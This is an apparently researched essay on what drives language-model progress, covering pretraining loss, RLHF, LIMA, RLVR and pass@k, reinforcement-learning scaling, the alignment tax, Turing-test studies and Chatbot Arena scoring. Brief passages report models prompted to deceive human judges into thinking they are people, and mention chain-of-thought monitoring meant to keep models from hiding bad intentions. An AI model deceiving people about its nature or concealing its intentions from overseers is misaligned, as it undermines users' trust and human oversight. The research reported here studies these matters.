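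A METR note suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can do better on benchmarks even if its base model has barely changed. ECI and MCI don't limit how many tokens a model can use, so their scores reflect both the strength of the base model and how well it uses extra tokens. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

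For example, suppose a laboratory's score rises by 10 points in each of two years. In the first year, 1 point comes from a better base model and 9 from better use of tokens. In the second, 7 come from the base model and 3 from tokens. Pretraining's contribution has grown sevenfold, but the total score rises at the same rate. If something like this happened at OpenAI, faster progress in pretraining only made up for slower gains elsewhere.

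One of Epoch AI's comparisons is consistent with the idea that freedom to use resources matters. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

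The mismatch may also come partly from the units. The statistical assumptions behind a capability index determine how much ability each point represents. In log-perplexity, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 need not represent the same gain in ability as a fall from 0.80 to 0.75. One line could therefore bend while the other did not, even if the underlying ability had changed smoothly.

### Different breaks at different laboratories

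Capability scores do have breaks, but at other times. The blogger nostalgebraist examined them in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026, before the loss curves came out. The best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory separately, the 2024 speed-up appeared in OpenAI's scores but not in Anthropic's, which had a speed-up of similar size in late 2025.

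| Laboratory and measure | Date of the break | Change in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ECI | mid-to-late 2024 | about 2× |
| Anthropic, ECI | late 2025 | about 2× |
| OpenAI, pretraining loss | February 2026 | about 7× (range 4× to 10×) |
| Anthropic, pretraining loss | 2026, less clear | no single figure |

Many people attribute Anthropic's break to the help its researchers get from coding agents. Nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents were still too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that the two similar breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. On this view, each laboratory sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice.

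Another LessWrong writer, dprkay (2026), prefers a mixture of causes. *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores in several ways. The data fit well with a sudden jump from Claude Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's researchers gained some of that extra speed by using Mythos themselves. A sudden jump from a larger model would be evidence for the compute explanation, but the faster progress afterwards could have several causes. With so few models, the same data support both explanations.

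### How much models improve at the same loss

The OpenAI comparisons show that models can improve a great deal at the same loss, but they come from one company in one period. Ivanov tried to estimate how much this kind of progress contributes more generally, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

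ECI = constant + perplexity effect × log-perplexity + time effect × release date

The log-perplexity here is adjusted so that it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The time effect is the yearly rise in ECI among models whose base models predict text equally well, and it was 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the time effect is equal to 52 per cent of that rate (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

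So roughly half the pace of open-weight progress would remain if base models stopped getting better at prediction. If this result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, Pachocki's proposed cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Laboratories facing a cap would probably put much more effort into post-training and inference compute than they do now.

The equation explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores, but it doesn't show what the time effect consists of. Better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training on the output of stronger closed models would all raise ECI at a fixed perplexity. The last of these could make the open-weight figure a poor guide to the frontier, because the leading laboratories have no stronger outside model to learn from. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine.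 The estimate changed more when the analysis covered only one laboratory's models.

At OpenAI the share must have been far above half between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when loss barely moved, and it probably fell in 2026.

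## What training after pretraining adds and what it costs

OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, but the two models differ in several ways. Experiments that start from one base model and vary only the later training show more clearly what that training adds.

### Small and tuned against large and untuned

The best-known of these experiments, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), came out several months before ChatGPT. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage and ranked competing answers to another 33,000. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it for RLHF on 31,000 prompts. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

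The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers, so a well-written prompt could supply part of what the tuning added.

This training took little compute. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used about 1.6 per cent as much as GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending on tuning was then more cost-effective than spending on larger models, at least for the requests that OpenAI's customers sent.

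The content of the training mattered too. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of tasks with instructions. InstructGPT won 73 per cent of comparisons against a common baseline, while the models tuned on the public collections won fewer than 30 per cent. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which those collections hardly covered.

If we measure progress by user preference, this is good evidence that the engineering of behaviour limited chatbots in 2022. GPT-3 had much of the knowledge it needed but often failed to do what people asked. The experiment also showed how a model picks up the habits of the people who judge its answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave a long, hedged answer about various theories. The team suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors who judged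 the answers to reward humility. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and usually just one of them judged each comparison.

### A thousand examples

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere (2023) asked how little tuning a strong base model needs. In *LIMA*, they trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, so 15 passes over them took only about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the largest of the small pretraining runs in the September 2026 experiment on text and recipes.

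Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 new prompts. The table shows how often they preferred LIMA or saw no clear difference.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

LIMA also beat a version of the same Llama model that the team had tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests on a smaller model, better and more varied examples helped, but adding more did not. The team found that perplexity did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they picked versions of the model by hand using 50 other prompts.

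Zhou and colleagues drew the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from these results. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, good conduct should take little tuning to teach, and the base model should set the limit on everything else.

The preference test was a weak basis for such a broad claim. GPT-4 still won 57 per cent of its comparisons. The team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and admitted that the writers of the training prompts had been in contact with the writers of the test prompts. Choosing between two travel itineraries also gives little evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

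### Is tuning only a matter of style?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by changing only the base model's last step, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. This was enough to make the model's answers safe and non-toxic, but the model still did worse than a fully tuned one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

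In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that knowledge can be easy to access without being stored in the last layer. They instead measure how much information must be added to a model for it to reach a given score, using the information's compressed length in bits. The added information can be a prompt, training examples or a small set of adjusted parameters.

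The amount of information added was often tiny. The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. Adding 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much larger additions hardly improved on that.

Other results from the same work fit the hypothesis less well. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6 gigabytes of additions to reach its best GSM8K score as a base model, 58.4 per cent. After its developers' full post-training, its best score was 82.8 per cent, with almost no additions. Nothing the team tried on the base model closed that 24-point gap. Some of the gain may have come from training on similar problems, though, because the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training.

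The length of an addition also doesn't measure how much work it took to find. The combination of a safe with a million possible settings takes only about 20 bits to write down, but a thief may have to try hundreds of thousands of settings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished addition, so post-training could add very little information and still take an enormous amount of compute.

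The hypothesis describes manners and format well but is much less convincing for reasoning, where most of the recent growth in post-training has been.

### How a checking program trains a model

Much of reasoning models' skill comes from RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. For example, the model gets a mathematics problem whose solution the developer knows. It writes 16 attempts, and the program gives 1 to each attempt that ends with the right answer and 0 to the others. If four are right, the average is 0.25. A common method, GRPO, subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.43, giving about +1.7 and −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The process then repeats with the updated model and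 another batch of problems.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Plain RLVR therefore depends on the base model sometimes succeeding.

The loop takes a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. A single step could therefore require up to 134 million tokens to produce 8,192 answers, each marked only right or wrong.

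RLVR may mostly change the reasoning a model writes out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on addition problems. Dalton could tell from the network's internal activity whether the model was carrying a digit about equally well before and after RLVR. But when the versions had to finish problems from one another's working, all of them answered more accurately with the working written after RLVR. Addition is a narrow test, and the model sometimes failed to stop writing, so the result may not carry over to harder reasoning.

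### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

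Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10 per cent of attempts and B in 2 per cent. After RLVR, the model solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem, while the base model can solve both.

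In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models in mathematics, programming and questions about images when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

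A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so the team read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote. They concluded that RLVR finds good reasoning that the base model can already produce. Training the base model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

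The best counterexample uses puzzles that no model could have seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old online game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model tried each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 0.03 per cent.

Ordinary RLVR also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The team first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions, and then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its score then rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of them. In a related set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of skills, but did badly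 on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Other replies suggest that the answer depends on the task and the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the two curves crossed at k = 64 for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but never crossed for a 32-billion-parameter model. At both sizes, training let the models solve more logic puzzles of a type that was probably rare in their pretraining text. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that look up information with tools over several rounds. The trained model's lead grew with more attempts, mainly because it made better use of what it found, not because it searched for different things.

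Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments. In mathematics, training usually raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The team also used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Training cut the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

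Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare strategy, so some of these may not have been new. But the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less than it seems to. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 0.01 to 1 per cent. Over 1,024 attempts, the model's chance of solving it at least once rises from about 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. One could argue that training only made an existing ability more reliable, but anyone using the model would call the ability new.

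*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, and may lead to new behaviour on slightly harder ones. Post-training can therefore achieve more with a better base model, but giving partial credit and choosing tasks well can improve a model more than its first hundred attempts suggest.

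### The returns on more reinforcement learning

When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it reported that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. The company had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer tenfold, and still saw clear gains. Because it increased both, the announcement doesn't show how much of the gain came from training.

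Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, isolated the training. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems they had kept out of training. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

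R₀ is the starting score and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the score approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, with a starting score of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the score would be 40 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 46.7 after 20,000, 52 after 40,000 and 55.6 after 80,000. Each doubling raises the score, but by less than the one before.

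When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the score at 100,000. They also found that different methods have different ceilings. For example, the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model rounded numbers slightly differently, so they calculated different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which the old method could not have reached with any amount of extra compute. Most of the other changes they tried affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

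Larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover these results) reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in training compute, as it does in pretraining.

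Not every run has flattened. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a training system under which MAI-Thinking-1 keeps improving log-linearly over many thousands of steps, so each doubling of compute adds about the same gain. This is compatible with an S-curve, which is nearly straight in the middle. Cheng and colleagues derive both shapes from one model of how training shifts a network between strategies. In their tests, how well early results predicted later ones depended on the training problems and the benchmark.

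### Is reinforcement learning a poor use of compute?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales badly. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model reason about 100 times as long raised its AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning must increase by twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same gain, so 10,000 times the training improves the score about as much as 100 times the reasoning.

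Ord thought this had not mattered earlier because laboratories began with so little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 per cent. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the period when reinforcement learning could bring gains for little extra compute was nearly over, and that most further progress from compute would have to come from longer reasoning, which uses more compute for every answer.

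The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a ratio taken from a few charts, mostly of results from one competition, and some of the charts have no numbers on the compute axis. The ratio is also specific to particular methods and base models. In the previous experiments, the precision fix and the larger model both made reinforcement learning more productive. Ord also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen quickly. Reinforcement learning should go further on a better base model than it did on o1's.

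Longer reasoning isn't a separate alternative either, because, as Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of long chains of thought. If a laboratory stopped improving that skill, extra reasoning would probably help less on harder tasks.

The choice between more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also depends on how heavily people use the model. If a laboratory has spent equally on pretraining and reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 4.5 times the original total cost of training. By Ord's ratio, getting the same gain from longer reasoning triples the cost of answering users, which adds twice the original cost of answering them. More reinforcement learning is therefore cheaper if the laboratory spends over 2.25 times as much on answering users as on training. A popular chatbot could well pass that threshold.

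Even with these objections, Ord's argument shows that compute can limit post-training too. In 2022, RLHF used so little compute compared with pretraining that the supply of chips hardly limited it. Another large gain from RLVR may now take as much compute as building the base model did, or several times more. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, since progress in methods tends to accompany access to compute. Post-training gains at a fixed pretraining loss are therefore not evidence against the view that compute limits progress.

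These results don't prove it, though. The S-curve holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a shortage of fresh problems could also flatten it. The results also all come from tasks that a program can grade.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at two reading-comprehension tests, a test about everyday situations, and translation from French. They called this an example of an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the everyday situations but still did worse on reading and translation. Simply penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point worked less well.

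Newer evidence suggests that basic safety training can leave most of a model's network unchanged. The 2025 test of the superficial alignment hypothesis found that changing a model's last step was enough to make its answers safe and non-toxic. But such light training may give incomplete protection. LIMA's 1,000 examples included 13 that showed how to handle harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

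Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show how unpredictable the side effects of training can be, although they involved mathematics rather than safety. The team trained Qwen and Gemma, two families of open models, on the same 48,000 problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. When they instead trained the models to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen declined less, perhaps because the solutions resembled its own.

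The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that earns a reward, while imitation strengthens only the strategy shown in the example. If this also applies to safety training, teaching a model to copy refusals written in an unfamiliar style could damage its reasoning more than rewarding it for any acceptable answer. The alignment tax would then depend on the training method and the base model.

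Comparing benchmark scores before and after training also misses some tradeoffs. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their chains of thought, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The company therefore gives up a training signal that might have improved the reasoning.

Developers may also want to remove an ability from a model, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Leaving material about attacks out of the training text might not be enough, because a model that programs well could work out many attacks without it. Removing the rest of the skill might also remove some of the programming ability that customers want.

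## Tests of whether chatbots behave like people

A large enough base model might talk like a person without much help, or developers might have to engineer that behaviour. Most tests of this use some version of the game the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. If human-like behaviour comes from scale, bigger and newer models should be mistaken for people more often whatever instructions they get, but if it takes engineering, prompts and tuning should matter more than size.

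### Chatbots written by hand

Before language models, programmers had to engineer conversation directly. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, applied fixed rules to the user's words. From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize went to the program that judges found most human-like. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) argued that the contest had no clear purpose and came too soon for the technology.

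The programs changed little over the following decades. After the 2017 contest, the programmer Brant read recent transcripts and, in *The dead dream of chatbots*, called even the winner "comically robotic". Perhaps the only progress was a larger stock of catch-all replies. Most of the bots, including the 2017 winner, used AIML, a markup language for scripting a bot's responses by hand.

Some judges have been fooled, so Brant's claim that none ever was isn't quite right. In 2008 a program called Elbot convinced three of twelve judges that it was human. At another event in 2014, Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and non-native English excused its mistakes. A well-chosen character could hide a program's lack of ability from at least some judges for a few minutes.

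Brant partly blamed a lack of corporate money, but also predicted that human-like conversation would come only as a "by-product" of more general intelligence. This prediction was half right. Language models had the general ability that the scripts lacked, but they didn't automatically pass for people. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022, since updated) describes a live test in which judges told OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person every time. They could tell partly because it declined to discuss politics, which was due to its training rather than a lack of ability.

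### One model, two prompts

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment, first reported in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

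Every language model received a basic prompt that described the game, listed recent news and told the model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were also told to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
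|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled how often it passed for a person. Both versions were the same model, with the same pretraining text, training compute and post-training. GPT-4.5 could therefore already pass for a person, though its default behaviour didn't show this. More data or compute might have helped, but a lack of them can't explain why it failed without the persona.

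The result for GPT-4o fits this reading. It did no better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years older. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI system to be sarcastic or rude. But in an earlier test, in which each judge talked to only one witness, GPT-4o with a persona had passed as human 77 per cent of the time.

Ability still matters, because a model has to be able to act out the persona it is given. GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than Llama with the same persona, and Jones and Bergen had chosen these two models and this prompt after trying seven models and five prompts. But more knowledge can also count against a model, because it has to hide more of what it knows to pass as human. Judges were most often right when they relied on signs such as a witness not knowing something that any AI system should know.

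Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that the researchers who wrote the persona deserve the credit. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. But they concede that the models could not work out from the basic prompt what would seem human. The behaviour explanation predicts this limit on the models' judgement of how to behave.

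### Replications in 2026

Jones and Bergen later ran a longer version of the test, giving the persona to GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. In 396 games of 15 minutes each, 205 Prolific workers picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Even with the extra time, judges couldn't reliably identify GPT-5 or Llama. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had with Prolific workers, but Llama's rate fell too, so the longer games may account for some of the difference.

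Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona. They gave it the same description of the game that human players received and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The players wrote in Finnish, which is much scarcer than English in training data, and could ask whatever they liked with no time limit. The researchers had predicted that judges would spot the model.

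The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, it is still possible that the judges would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. Even so, scarce Finnish text was not the obvious handicap that the data explanation would suggest.

Judges often relied on the wrong clues. Those who looked at language tended to take colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were wrong more often than right. One cited a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Questions about the known limits of language models worked better, but judges used them much less.

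Imitating a particular person requires information that general training doesn't provide. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues, acting as judges, picked the system over a friend doing the same impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, but the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Chance could easily explain either result. For now, the study is mainly useful for its method, which compares a machine's impersonation of someone with a friend's.

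### When people can't tell but a computer can

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine writes just as people do, or because the judge overlooks the differences. To separate these possibilities, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues collected answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings (*Beyond pass or fail*, 2026). More than 3,800 people then judged pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model.

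People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, their ability to pick out the machine's answer fell from 1.36 to 0.77, and their ability to pick out the person's fell from 1.10 to 0.27. But a simple statistical program, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could still separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent for GPT-4's. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people were.

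GPT-4's answers differed from people's most clearly in being longer, and this difference had mostly gone in GPT-5. This does not show that newer models become more human-like on their own, because a developer can shorten answers through post-training, or a user can ask for shorter ones. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4 in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of scale.

For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues asked nine open-weight models to reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They mixed these replies with an equal number written by people, then trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on part of the mixture to tell the two apart. BERT's accuracy on the remaining replies measured how detectable the models were, and 50 per cent accuracy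 was no better than guessing.

When the models had only a description of the user, BERT was right at least 85 per cent of the time. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered BERT's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description itself made almost no difference. Training the models further on users' replies sometimes made them harder to detect and sometimes easier.

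Larger models weren't harder to detect. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was about as easy to detect as much smaller models, and sometimes easier. Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, so the training that makes a model a useful assistant seems to make its writing less like that of ordinary people online.

Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 replies to the same post. They selected the reply that a second detector rated most human-like and, separately, the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The two selections matched only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, when chance would give 5 per cent. For Bluesky, the median similarity in meaning was 0.51 when they selected for meaning and 0.32 when they selected for human-like style. The paper calls this a "fundamental" trade-off, which is too strong, because choosing from 20 replies shows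 only that these models rarely produced both qualities together.

These results come from short social media replies, and all but one of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A detector trained on thousands of a model's replies is also far harder to fool than a stranger in a chat. But the 70-billion-parameter result is evidence against the idea that scale alone produces human-like writing, and the results for base models suggest that post-training is part of the reason it doesn't.

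### Do users want human-like answers?

Few customers would want an assistant that quarrels the way people do on political forums. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) tested whether users like a human-like tone. Its score for human-like tone compares the probability that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns to a text after "He said" or "She said" with the probability it assigns to the same text after "It said". "Hello!" gets a positive score because people usually say it, while computer code gets a negative one.

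Across five collections of human preferences, the answers people preferred had a slightly less human-like tone. The largest difference was about 4 per cent on the measure of human-like tone. Greetings were an exception, where people preferred a friendly opening to something like "State your query".

This doesn't show that tone caused the preference, because the two answers often came from different models, and the weaker model might also have been the chattier one. In one pair, a model claimed to be 30 years old and lost to one that said it was an AI.

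In a more direct test, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use a less human-like tone and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. People preferred the new version 40 per cent of the time and the original 36 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Some people found the original friendlier, while others disliked its pleasantries or its apologies for things it couldn't feel sorry about. Users seem not to care much whether a chatbot's tone is human-like, at least in general-purpose chat.

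The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that human-likeness is the wrong goal. In 1993 he criticised what he called "the Humpty Dumpty syndrome", the habit of describing machines in human terms, because it misleads users. In a New York Times report quoted by the data site FlowingData, he calls the persistent desire for human-seeming machines a "zombie idea". When ChatGPT apologised for refusing a request, he suggested that it should instead explain that OpenAI had designed it not to answer such requests. The apology makes the refusal sound like the machine's own choice rather than the company's.

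If Shneiderman is right, a chatbot can improve without passing the Turing test. His objection does not refute the rest of the behaviour explanation, because an assistant that never pretends to be a person still has to be clear, tactful and useful.

### How votes become scores

Developers usually measure such qualities through preference votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then converts the votes into a score for each model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it first used Elo, the rating system from chess, and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which has a firmer statistical basis. The formula is

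P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two models' scores. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the scores differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. On the chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that is about 70 points. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. *OSCAR* (2026), which fits the same formula to 1,689 human votes on six models, counts a tie as half a win.

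GPT-4.5's persona prompt added about 275 points under this conversion, against the same human witnesses, which gives a sense of how much conduct can matter.

The formula assumes that one score can describe a model. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 69 per cent of the time. This prediction can fail if voters want different things, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a study which found that Arena votes violate the one-score assumption. The comparisons must also be a fair sample, because a model that mostly faced the requests it handles best would get too high a score.

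Style can sway the votes too. Arena's "style control" adds the answers' length and formatting to the formula to estimate how much they affect the vote. If longer answers accounted for 0.2 of the 0.41 difference behind A's 60 per cent win rate, A would win about 55 per cent of the time with answers of equal length. This correction is useful for comparing what models know, but it can remove something users value, because word count doesn't distinguish padding from a better explanation.

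### How disagreement limits a score

Voters often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares users' votes with those of two experts in 160 contests involving GPT-4 Turbo. Users agreed with an expert 73 to 83 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time when GPT-4 Turbo faced the small Llama 2 13B, but only 79 per cent when it faced GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users' mistakes and to factual errors that users missed.

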